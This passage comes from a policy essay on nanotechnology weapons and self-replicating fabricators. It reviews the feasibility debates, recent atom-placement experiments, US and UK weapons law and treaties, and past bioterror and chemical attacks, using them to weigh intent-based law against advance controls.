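| 1 MJ | About 2 days |
| 0.1 MJ | About 6 hours |

Finney wrote that with the most efficient design everything might be over in as little as 76 seconds. That figure comes from a part of the paper that ignores heat and assumes a one-second copying time, which Freitas thought was probably unachievable. Finney's argument doesn't depend on that figure, because even six hours would hardly be enough for a government to organise a defence, though seven months might be.

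Freitas had partly anticipated this. He argued that early machines would be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of plant and animal, and that nobody had a design anywhere near 0.1 MJ. Finney replied that the paper hadn't limited its conclusions to early machines.

He also objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages: they could build up stocks beforehand, their robots wouldn't have to spend effort copying themselves, and destroying a machine is easier than building one. Freitas conceded that only the stocks would remain fully useful once hostile machines stopped multiplying and began to destroy.

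One of his defences would use 10²¹ microscopic robots to examine every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney's best objection is that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the paper's attacking replicators are less efficient than a plant. Heat-detecting satellites might well catch the first crude replicators, but an attacker with technology as advanced as those defensive robots would probably build more efficient ones.

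### Factories instead of free-living replicators

Phoenix and Drexler changed the argument in 2004 with *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a paper that Freitas quotes at length. It described factories that would need no free-living replicators and could not move about, feed on natural resources or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler wanted the law to prohibit free-living replicators, though they thought that building one would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They were more worried about other weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment, and they recommended treating the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control.

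Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that helps to explain why an accident is unlikely. A free-living replicator would have to combine five capabilities in one tiny package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell, to keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light
- control, meaning a full set of building instructions and a computer to read them
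- metabolism, to break down whatever it finds into simple ingredients
- fabrication, to turn those ingredients into new machinery

The fabricators inside a factory would need only the last of these and would stop working if removed. The Center concluded that there was no risk of accidentally creating a free-living replicator. That may well be true of ordinary manufacturing, but a replicator built deliberately as an experiment could still escape.

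The Center saw almost no military or commercial use for such a machine and only limited use for terrorists. It worried more about blackmailers, and about hobbyists who might release one for the challenge, as some people do with computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle retell a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer who had put a program online that wrote malicious software for anyone who answered a few questions. Skilled programmers often publish such code without spreading it themselves, and people who barely understand it then release it. Laws based on intent fit such cases poorly, because a teenager who releases a replicator as a prank doesn't intend to kill anybody.

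The shift from free-living replicators to factories also makes Freitas's satellites less useful. A fabricator that made weapons in a garage would not warm the planet, though it might still use a lot of energy. Making 10,000 one-kilogram drones at 100 MJ per kilogram would take about 280,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what 25 American homes use in a year. If the owner drew this from the grid in a week, the electricity company would notice. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the same drones would need only 280 kilowatt-hours, which one home can use in ten days. Whether energy could be a bottleneck therefore depends on the same unknown efficiency that Freitas and Finney disagreed about.

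### The dispute over feasibility

These calculations assume that molecular manufacturing is possible. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, believed that Drexler's version was not. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters between them.

Smalley had argued that a machine could not assemble things atom by atom, because its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right positions to react through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon.

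Drexler answered that his factories would use computers and conveyors, not enzymes, to bring molecules together, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He thought a robot arm would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

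Smalley and Drexler each had a stake in the outcome. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology and accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler wanted a coordinated programme to build the factories and warned that failing to develop them would amount to unilateral disarmament.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review for the US Congress, a National Research Council committee found that the proposals used accepted science but lacked experiments to support many of their central ideas. The committee compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space travel, which came long before anyone could build the rockets. It concluded that the eventual speed, error rates and energy efficiency of the proposed factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The length of the warning that Freitas had promised depended on that efficiency, so it could not be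 reliably predicted either.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms. It calculated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, industry would reach that scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. Industry would still not have a fabricator, because a machine that draws fine patterns on a chip can't build a whole product such as a laptop.

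### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Experimenters have since tested part of Smalley's argument. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface, but the exact arrangement of atoms at the tip's end is hard to determine. To get around this problem, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced specially designed molecules that stand on a surface and produce an image of the tip. The same molecules can also add atoms to the tip or remove them, and the experimenters used them to remove hydrogen atoms reproducibly.

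Cowie and colleagues used this method to make the carbon patterns in 2026. They also joined carbon pairs to pairs already in place, forming chains of four atoms. Across the four kinds of step they counted, they got the intended result in 327 of 351 attempts, or 93%. They worked in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, by pushing molecules together and pulling them apart. For these reactions, at least, Smalley was wrong to expect mostly unintended results.

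Smalley was right that control is difficult. Cowie and colleagues had first covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the sites they wanted. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports that on bare silicon, the same tool deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. A redesigned tool, with one key atom replaced and shorter legs, was used to remove silicon instead and succeeded in all 163 attempts. A hundred of those were at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is warmer than the earlier four degrees but still about −196°C. The list of reliable reactions remains short, as Smalley predicted, but chemists can lengthen it by designing new tools.

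A 93% success rate per step, though impressive for an experiment, is far too low for manufacturing. At that rate, the chance of completing nine steps without a mistake is about 52%, and for 100 steps it is about 1 in 1,400. A machine building Freitas's 70-million-atom replicator one atom at a time would have an even chance of making no mistakes only if it failed no more than about once in every 100 million steps. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement, and the experimenters have already removed a stray silicon atom that one step left behind.

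A larger gap is that the equipment can't make its own tools, which are molecules that chemists produce by conventional methods. Each molecule transfers carbon once, and then the experimenters move to a fresh one.

The work has a commercial purpose. It comes from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which wants to sell three-dimensional atomically precise manufacturing and has funding from the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle, who spent years writing about how to keep replicators safe, co-wrote both 2026 papers.

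In his letters Drexler also described a route through biology, in which molecules that assemble themselves in water would help to build better tools. Chemists have made DNA structures that guide the assembly of copies of themselves, but only from strands that the chemists supply, so these structures have nothing like the metabolism on the Center's list. AI has changed expectations more here than in work with microscopes, because programs can now design proteins that don't exist in nature. They may eventually design better tools for placing atoms too. But researchers would still have to make and test each tool because, as the National Research Council pointed out, showing on a computer that a structure could exist doesn't show how to build it.

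### When to write the rule

To regulate fabricators today, a government would have to define a machine that nobody has built. A law covering every device that places atoms precisely would also apply to work on computer chips, a problem Reynolds warned a broad ban would have. A law covering only machines that copy themselves would apply to nothing that exists now, and it might later miss a factory that could make weapons but could not copy itself.

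A legal definition of nanotechnology weapons can easily leave out important threats. If legislators had read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and written a ban in 1990, they would probably have prohibited replicators that forage in the wild. By 2004 Drexler thought the greater danger lay in weapons that didn't need to replicate, which the ban would not have covered.

Drexler told Smalley that a desktop factory could build more factories, so waiting to regulate also has dangers. If every unrestricted machine copied itself once a week, one machine would become about a million in 20 weeks, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. Drexler had calculated that a manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, the same growth would take less than six hours, though in practice the owners would run short of raw materials and power. KurzweilAI's *CRN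 analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) quotes Phoenix's warning that "panicked last-minute policy will be bad policy".

A government could reduce both risks by first requiring laboratories to report certain milestones in confidence, such as the first machine to make one of its own tools, the first to work reliably at room temperature, and the first to copy itself. At present the government might not learn of these in time, since CBN Nano Technologies treats the data behind its experiments as intellectual property. A reporting rule would be an advance control as light as Mill's register of poisons, and it would apply to a handful of laboratories instead of millions of owners. It would not expose a laboratory that worked in secret, but it would let officials wait to write a licensing law until they had a real machine to describe, as long as its builders reported it before they sold the first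 copy.

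## What criminal law and treaties already cover

Until a legislature writes such a law, anyone who misused a fabricator would face only existing laws. Defenders of intent-based law think these are enough. Reading the laws partly tests this view, because they specify what a person must do, and what he must know or intend, before the police may arrest him.

### Planning an attack or helping with one

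Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The penalty can be life imprisonment, or death if the crime kills someone. Owning such a weapon does not by itself violate this section. For an attempt, federal courts require intent to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it, while a conspiracy requires an agreement with at least one other person.

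The section covers only four kinds of weapon: those that injure people with toxic chemicals, those that involve a biological agent or toxin, those designed to release dangerous radiation, and "destructive devices", a term from firearms law that includes bombs, grenades and mines. Because of this last category, a weapon can be covered even if it is not capable of mass destruction. A jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under this section for the pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013. The section does not cover a weapon that works in some other way, however many people it could kill.

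Two other sections of the U.S. Code apply before an attack. Section 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". Section 229 does much the same for chemical weapons and also forbids helping anyone "in any way" to break it. Someone who grows a deadly germ as a weapon can be imprisoned for life even if he hasn't chosen a target, but the prosecution has to prove that he meant the germ to be a weapon.

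According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a person who gives instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction is guilty under Section 842(p) if he intends someone to use them for a federal crime of violence, or if he knows that the recipient intends to. The U.S. Code sets the maximum sentence at 20 years. The section does nothing about the unilateralist's curse, because a researcher who posts a weapon design publicly in the sincere belief that it will help defenders has neither the intent nor the knowledge required for guilt.

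Supplying money, equipment or training can also be a crime. Under section 2339A, the supplier must know or intend that someone will use the help to prepare or carry out a listed crime, such as those in sections 175, 229 and 2332a. Section 2339B bans support for foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations. The supporter must know about the designation or the group's terrorism, but need not intend to assist an attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld this ban as applied to people who wanted to teach two such groups how to settle disputes peacefully.

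### Crimes that need no hostile purpose

Other parts of American law don't require prosecutors to prove that anyone meant harm. In October 2001, soon after someone posted anthrax to journalists and politicians, Congress added a second offence to section 175. Anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies can now get up to ten years in prison. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by post, and prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because this offence didn't exist yet.

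Section 175b of the U.S. Code covers a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins called select agents. Anyone who possesses one without the required registration can go to prison for five years. "Restricted persons" may not possess one at all. They include fugitives, people convicted of a serious crime, users of illegal drugs, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and anyone who has ever been committed to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the American government considers sponsors of terrorism are also restricted, unless they are permanent residents. An Iranian doctoral student on a visa therefore can't handle anthrax in an American laboratory, even if she is harmless and her supervisor needs her help.

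The rule on smallpox is stricter. Section 175c bans everyone from making, acquiring or possessing the virus unless they act under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The minimum sentence is 25 years, whatever the person's purpose. The ban also covers altered viruses that keep more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. Congress explained in 2004 that a private person or company has "no legitimate reason" to possess smallpox, an atomic weapon or a portable anti-aircraft missile without explicit government permission. This reasoning is close to Mill's view that the law could ban poison outright if people used it only for murder.

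The government can also seize a biological agent without convicting its owner. Under sections 176 and 177 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, officials can seek a warrant to seize an agent that has no apparent peaceful justification, or a court order to stop someone from producing it. In an emergency, they can seize and destroy it without a warrant if they have probable cause. The government must then show at a hearing that its case is more likely true than not, and the owner can win by showing that the agent has a peaceful purpose and the quantity is reasonable.

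| Section | What it punishes | What the person must know or intend | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2332a | Using a weapon of mass destruction, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to | For an attempt or conspiracy, intent to use it | Life, or death if someone dies |
| 175(a) | Making or possessing a biological weapon | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing a biological agent without a reasonable peaceful justification | Knowledge of possession | 10 years |
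| 175b | Possessing a select agent while unregistered or restricted | Knowledge of possession | 5 years if unregistered, 10 if restricted |
| 175c | Making or possessing smallpox virus | Knowledge of the conduct | Life |
| 229 | Making, possessing or using a chemical weapon | Knowledge, and a prohibited purpose or an unjustified type or quantity | Any number of years, or life imprisonment or death if someone dies |
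| 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use weapons | Intent that someone commit violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | 20 years |
| 2339A | Supplying help for a listed crime | Knowledge or intent that someone will use it for the crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| 2339B | Supporting a designated terrorist group | Knowledge of the designation or of the group's terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

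Existing law therefore already works partly by restricting people in advance. Anyone who says that America's laws on weapons of mass destruction make licences unnecessary is relying on laws that include compulsory registration and a list of people who may not apply. They can reply that only a few hundred laboratories want to work with plague, whereas millions of families might want a fabricator. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how many people a rule burdens and how heavily. Anyone who relies on it has given up the principle that the law must always wait for a sign of bad intent.

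### Bond v. United States

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her husband was the father of her best friend's baby. Over several months she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a painful rash. The friend usually saw the chemicals and avoided them, and her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

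Bond was guilty on a literal reading of section 229, because she used toxic chemicals for revenge, which is not a permitted purpose. According to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, the section defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a peaceful purpose or one of a few other permitted uses.

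In 2014 all nine justices nevertheless ruled for Bond. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said Congress had passed the law to carry out a treaty on chemical warfare and had not clearly meant it to cover ordinary assaults, which the states prosecute. He pointed out that, read literally, the law would treat a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar as possessing a chemical weapon. The other three justices thought the law clearly covered Bond, but that Congress had no constitutional power to go that far.

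Roberts accepted that, after the decision, the federal government could still prosecute terrorism and acts that might cause mass suffering. The decision also shows that defining a weapon by its purpose can make a law too broad. Such a definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it also covers ordinary household chemicals, and ambitious prosecutors may use it in cases that have nothing to do with war. A similar law about fabricators could classify any object that someone made to hurt another person as a nanotechnology weapon.

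### Earlier arrest in Britain

British law allows the police to intervene earlier than American law does in some cases. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, any conduct in preparation for terrorism is a crime if the person intends to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it, and the maximum sentence is life. Buying a train ticket could be enough if prosecutors prove that intent, whereas an American prosecutor would have to show a substantial step toward the crime.

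Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 goes further, because it does not require a terrorist purpose. It punishes anyone who collects information likely to be useful to a terrorist and has no reasonable excuse. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that a mentally ill prisoner who had gathered notes on explosives to annoy the prison staff did not have a reasonable excuse. If fabricators existed, the same section could apply to someone who downloaded a weapon design out of curiosity and never loaded it into one. The American section on instruction would apply only to the person who passed the design on, and only if he had the necessary intent or knowledge. The British approach lets the police intervene earlier, but it also punishes people who are far from hurting anybody, which is what Ashworth and Zedner warned against.

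Section 5 covers only violence meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so it doesn't apply to a man who wants to kill a crowd just to see what happens. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 has no such limit. Under it, producing or keeping a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 and had no clear ideology, pleaded guilty to making the poison ricin under this act. Keeping the ricin at home was already a crime, but the police found it only after the murders.

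Since 2001, Britain has also required anyone who wants to keep certain dangerous germs to notify the government first, and the Home Secretary can bar named people from access to them.

### What the treaties prohibit

The British and American rules on purpose, type and quantity come from two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same approach to toxic chemicals. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion. It allows the use of chlorine to treat water, for example, but not to fill artillery shells.

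The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose criterion covers even chemicals missing from its lists, which mainly guide inspections. When someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, the lists didn't yet include that family of chemicals. The attack still broke the treaty because the poison had no peaceful purpose. Member countries added the chemicals to the lists the following year.

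Fabricators would make the criterion harder to apply, because type and quantity are useful evidence only while an attacker has to keep a stockpile, such as 50 litres of a toxin in his garage that he can hardly claim to need for research. Someone who plans to print ten thousand drones next week may own only a design file and an ordinary machine today, so the police would have to prove his purpose in some other way.

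Both treaties bind governments and require them to pass laws that apply to people in their territory. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, countries exchange effectively voluntary declarations that nobody checks. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five members have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting a weapons programme in Ukraine, and the Council refused to open an investigation. Part of the difficulty, according to *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry* (Nasu and Faunce, 2010), is that the more money a dual-use technology can earn, the less willing governments are to let anyone supervise it strictly. If that is right, fabricators would be among the hardest machines to put under inspection.

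Neither treaty was written mainly with terrorists in mind, so in 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which binds every country. Governments must ban private groups and individuals from making, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also track and guard the materials and control their export. The resolution therefore already requires advance controls as well as criminal penalties, but only for these three kinds of weapon.

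### Would a replicator count?

The American legal definition of a biological agent may not cover a replicator built from carbon and silicon that feeds on living things. Such a machine could cause the harms the definition lists, which include death, damage to the environment and the "deterioration of food, water, equipment, supplies, or material of any kind". But the definition also requires the cause to be a microorganism, an infectious substance or a component of one. A prosecutor could argue that a machine that spreads from body to body is infectious. The defence would answer that a machine is not a microorganism, and courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

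Whether the law covers the machine might depend on how it was built. If engineers followed Drexler's biological route and assembled it from proteins and DNA, a court could more easily call it a synthesised component of a microorganism. A carbon machine that did the same damage might be legal to own. The law would also cover a machine of any material designed to carry a known toxin into people's bodies, because it would count as a delivery system.

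Chemical weapons law has a different gap. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) chapter, like the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as one that harms humans or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". That would arguably cover a replicator that digested flesh, but not one that cut blood vessels. The definition also omits plants, so it would not cover a machine that destroyed only crops.

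Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies military technology, has proposed ways to close these gaps. As Ibrügger reports, he wants the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree that it covers microscopic systems that can enter the body, even if they are partly or fully artificial. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, he proposes that any damage inside a cell by an agent smaller than a cell should count as chemical action. Governments could adopt both proposals as interpretations without rewriting the treaties. These interpretations would cover most machines that attack people from inside the body, but perhaps not one that consumed crops or bridges. National courts also couldn't convict anyone under them until legislatures had changed the definitions in national law.

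A simpler remedy would be for governments to restrict free-living replicators the way they restrict smallpox. In 2004 a committee of the German parliament suggested that governments consider banning machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, unless someone could show that such machines are impossible. A ban would burden hardly anyone, since manufacturers have no use for a machine that gathers its own materials from the environment. However, it would not cover the weapons that Drexler later considered more dangerous. American law already treats a drone that carries explosives as a destructive device, but it would not treat even ten thousand drones that kill with blades as destructive devices or as a weapon of mass destruction.

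### Proposals for new treaties

Nasu and Faunce found that no treaty had provisions specifically about what they call nano-weapons. They use the term broadly, and most of their examples are present-day weapons unrelated to molecular manufacturing. One is an American bomb that sprays powdered tungsten over a radius of about four metres. The air force developed it to spare bystanders, but doctors worried that the particles were too small to find and remove. A 1980 agreement bans weapons that injure people mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect. Its literal wording may allow the bomb, because an X-ray might still detect the particles, but an interpretation based on its purpose probably wouldn't.

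They conclude that arms control treaties are too narrow to cover new weapons, while the general principles of the law of war are too vague. Those principles forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, for instance, but a government can nearly always argue that the suffering was necessary. In 1996 the International Court of Justice would not declare even nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance. This account is convincing for war between states, but it applies less to private attackers, because murder laws already forbid them to kill anyone with any weapon.

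They also doubt that governments will agree on a treaty before somebody uses the weapons, since most bans have followed a weapon's use. They would rather strengthen an existing duty to check whether each new weapon is lawful. A few military experts usually do these checks in private. Clearer guidance and published reports would let outsiders judge the results, but terrorists would not report their weapons.

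Altmann goes further. He would ban robots that kill without a human decision, all unmanned mobile killing systems, guns that contain no metal, and missiles below a length limit set somewhere between 20 and 50 centimetres. These bans would cover both the drones with blades and those with bombs. He would enforce them with on-site inspections. He wants the United States to go first because its technical lead, which looked more secure in 2005 than it does now, would let it do so safely.

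The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, a 2002 essay by the political scientist Sean Howard, contains sketches of two complete treaties. Howard modelled the first on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and called its subject "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. Every country could explore and engineer inner space only for peaceful purposes, and nobody could develop or test a nanotechnological weapon. Private work would need "authorisation and continuing supervision" from a government, which would be liable for any damage abroad. Countries could also inspect each other's facilities after reasonable notice.

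The first draft is therefore an advance control, despite its promise of free exploration. It would work tolerably while only a few dozen laboratories did the research, much as the original treaty works because few organisations can launch a rocket. It would break down once fabricators were on sale. Howard opened all "equipment and devices" to foreign inspectors, which, read literally, includes household fabricators.

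Howard's second draft would ban all engineering of atoms and molecules. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would monitor the whole world and carry out challenge inspections. The preamble calls nanotechnology "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", a phrase the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had used of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Unlike the hydrogen bomb, which has one use, the technology Howard would ban includes computer chips, many new medicines and the 18 carbon atoms that Cowie and colleagues arranged in Canada. Howard admitted that his reasoning would also lead to the abolition of nuclear energy and research. He offered both drafts only to start a debate and saw no realistic chance of early negotiations.

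### A plotter, a hobbyist and a seller

A hypothetical case can show how much protection these laws give. Three Americans live in a future where shops sell unrestricted fabricators and nobody has changed the law.

The plotter wants to attack a football crowd with explosive drones. If he recruits a friend, both are guilty of conspiracy once they agree on the plan, and the police can arrest them before either has used the fabricator. If he works alone, he can legally buy the fabricator, study the stadium and think about murder for years. He becomes guilty of an attempt when he takes a substantial step, such as loading the weapon design after writing down the date of the match. When he finishes the first armed drone, he also breaks the National Firearms Act, which makes it a crime to possess an unregistered destructive device, so the police no longer need to prove that he has a target.

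If a plotter builds bladed drones or a replicator, federal prosecutors may find that section 2332a doesn't apply, but every state punishes attempted murder, whatever the weapon. Existing law is broad enough to cover him, but somebody has to notice him in time, and they may have only a week if the machine can produce his arsenal that quickly.

A hobbyist might build a foraging replicator for the challenge, as other people write computer viruses, and keep it in a sealed jar. She doesn't want to hurt anyone and hasn't used the replicator or threatened anybody with it, so section 2332a, the US law on weapons of mass destruction, doesn't apply. A replicator made of carbon probably isn't a biological agent, and even if it were, she could say that she made it for research. She doesn't have to register it as a bomb either. The British terrorism laws would be little better, since nothing suggests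 that she has a cause. If the jar broke and people died, prosecutors could charge her with manslaughter, if they survived, but only after the deaths. If she had made smallpox for the same reason, she would have faced at least 25 years in prison even if it never escaped.

If a plotter buys a fabricator with cash, gives no name and asks how quickly it can make ten thousand copies of something, a seller who asks no questions may be hard to convict under section 2339A. Prosecutors must prove he knew or intended that the machine would help in a crime the statute lists. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) is demanding. The seller must believe there is a high probability that the machine will be used this way and take deliberate steps to avoid finding out, and merely failing to ask meets neither requirement.

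The victims' families would probably have trouble suing him for aiding terrorism, too. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack on an Istanbul nightclub by letting the Islamic State use services open to everybody. State negligence law might be stricter, but the families would generally have to show that he had reason to expect the danger. This gives him a perverse incentive not to ask what the machine is for, because an alarming answer would give him the knowledge that could send him to prison.

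The rules for select agents avoid this problem. Under section 175b, a laboratory supplier commits a crime if he transfers plague bacteria to someone whom he has "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered, so a customer's suspicious silence is evidence against the supplier. No equivalent rule covers someone who sells a fabricator, because there is no register of fabricator buyers. Congress could create one, or simply require sellers to identify their customers, but either measure would be an advance control.

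## What the record of past attackers shows

Existing laws can't stop an attacker whom nobody notices in time, but past attackers often gave warning signs. Investigators misread some signs and reacted slowly to others, and in one case they found the man in time but had little to charge him with.

### Salad bars in Oregon

In the autumn of 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. They lived in a large commune nearby and hoped to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. The attack, a trial run, made 751 people ill but killed nobody, and the commune then gave up the plan.

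The commune was already in open conflict with the county, and two county officials had fallen ill that summer after drinking water on a visit there. But deliberate food poisoning looks much like an accidental outbreak, and health officials blamed the restaurants' staff. The truth came out a year later, when Rajneesh accused his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and investigators found the outbreak strain in the commune's laboratory.

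Once the police knew who was responsible, existing law was enough to punish them. Sheela pleaded guilty to charges including assault and product tampering, and served less than two and a half years. Advance controls might not have stopped her either, because the commune had a licensed medical laboratory, which bought the bacteria from an ordinary supplier. Suppliers went on selling germs much as before for another decade, and health investigators held back their full study until 1997 for fear of imitators.

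### Aum Shinrikyo

The police had many more chances to stop Aum Shinrikyo. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. In 1989 members killed a disillusioned follower, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. After a humiliating election defeat in 1990, the leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered biological weapons. His followers sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. The spraying harmed nobody, and the police didn't notice it.

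That autumn, police arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The sect took the arrests as a sign of an approaching raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. In 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from another failed attack, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

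In June 1994 the sect released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The local police fixed on a resident as their main suspect. Evidence against the sect then accumulated for months:

- Within a month of the attack, police traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the sect's front companies.
- On 16 November, a police laboratory confirmed sarin residue in soil from near the sect's compound.
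- On 1 January 1995, the Yomiuri newspaper reported the residue on its front page, as Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*, recalls.
- In February, members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died. This gave the Tokyo police jurisdiction, and they planned a raid for 22 March.

The sect attacked the subway on 20 March. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Later counts give 14 dead.

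*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a book by Takashi Kakimi, the official who oversaw the investigation, and explains the delay. Before the kidnapping, only three prefectural forces could investigate the sect. Senior officers feared for the lives of anyone who raided a sarin plant, and the police needed protective clothing from the military. Six Tokyo police employees were followers of the sect and may have warned the group. Kakimi later told The Asahi Shimbun, in *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*, that the police could have searched the sect's buildings before completing their investigations.

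Japan had no specific ban on making sarin until April 1995, but preparing for murder was already a crime, and prosecutors later used that charge against sect members who had built the plant. Defenders of intent-based law can therefore argue, largely correctly in this case, that the law was adequate and the police were too slow. But the police had plenty of time to make mistakes and still catch the sect, because it took five years to get from its first failed attacks to the subway attack, whereas someone with a fabricator might need only a week.

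The case also offers some support for keeping records of purchases. The sect avoided ordering germs from established collections, and Bleek presumes it feared that investigators could trace them. It ended up with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Mill hoped his register of poisons would work in the same way. But Bleek thinks the sect would probably have failed even with a deadly strain, because it lacked the practical skill to grow and spread one.

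### Plague by post

Less than two months after the Tokyo attack, Larry Wayne Harris of Ohio paid $300 for plague bacteria from a supplier in Maryland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, he inspected wells and tanks for a food-testing laboratory and had told colleagues there that he was a white supremacist. He used the laboratory's certification without permission. The Southeast Missourian's *Renegade microbiologists worry federal agents* reports that he called the supplier to ask where his order was, and the employee who took the call became suspicious and alerted the authorities. The supplier might have suspected nothing if he had waited.

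The Spokesman-Review reported that officers found three vials in the glove compartment of Harris's car, and rifles, blasting caps and white separatist literature at his house. The plague bacteria had lost much of their potency. Harris said he was researching a book on defence against biological warfare. No law prohibited possessing plague, so prosecutors relied on his lie about his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and got 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to The Cincinnati Enquirer. The court also forbade him to obtain germs except at approved laboratories where he had a verified job. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* traces wider rules of this kind to his case, since Congress passed a law on dangerous germs the following year.

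In February 1998 the FBI arrested Harris again, in Las Vegas, with what it thought was anthrax but was actually harmless vaccine. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of the Justice Department* (1998) announced that prosecutors were dropping the charges, though they still accused him of breaking his probation. The Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) described how people in his home town had by then spent nearly three years wondering whether he wanted to prevent germ warfare or start it.

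Fraud law was a poor substitute for a rule about germs. It barely punished a white supremacist with plague in his car, and it could be harsh on harmless people. In 2004 prosecutors charged the artist Steven Kurtz and the geneticist Robert Ferrell with mail and wire fraud because Ferrell had bought two common bacteria for Kurtz to use in an art project. The maximum penalty was 20 years in prison, according to The Scientist's *Geneticist pleads guilty to misdemeanor in "art bioterror" case*. Ferrell eventually pleaded guilty to a minor postal offence, and a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz.

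### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to two American senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

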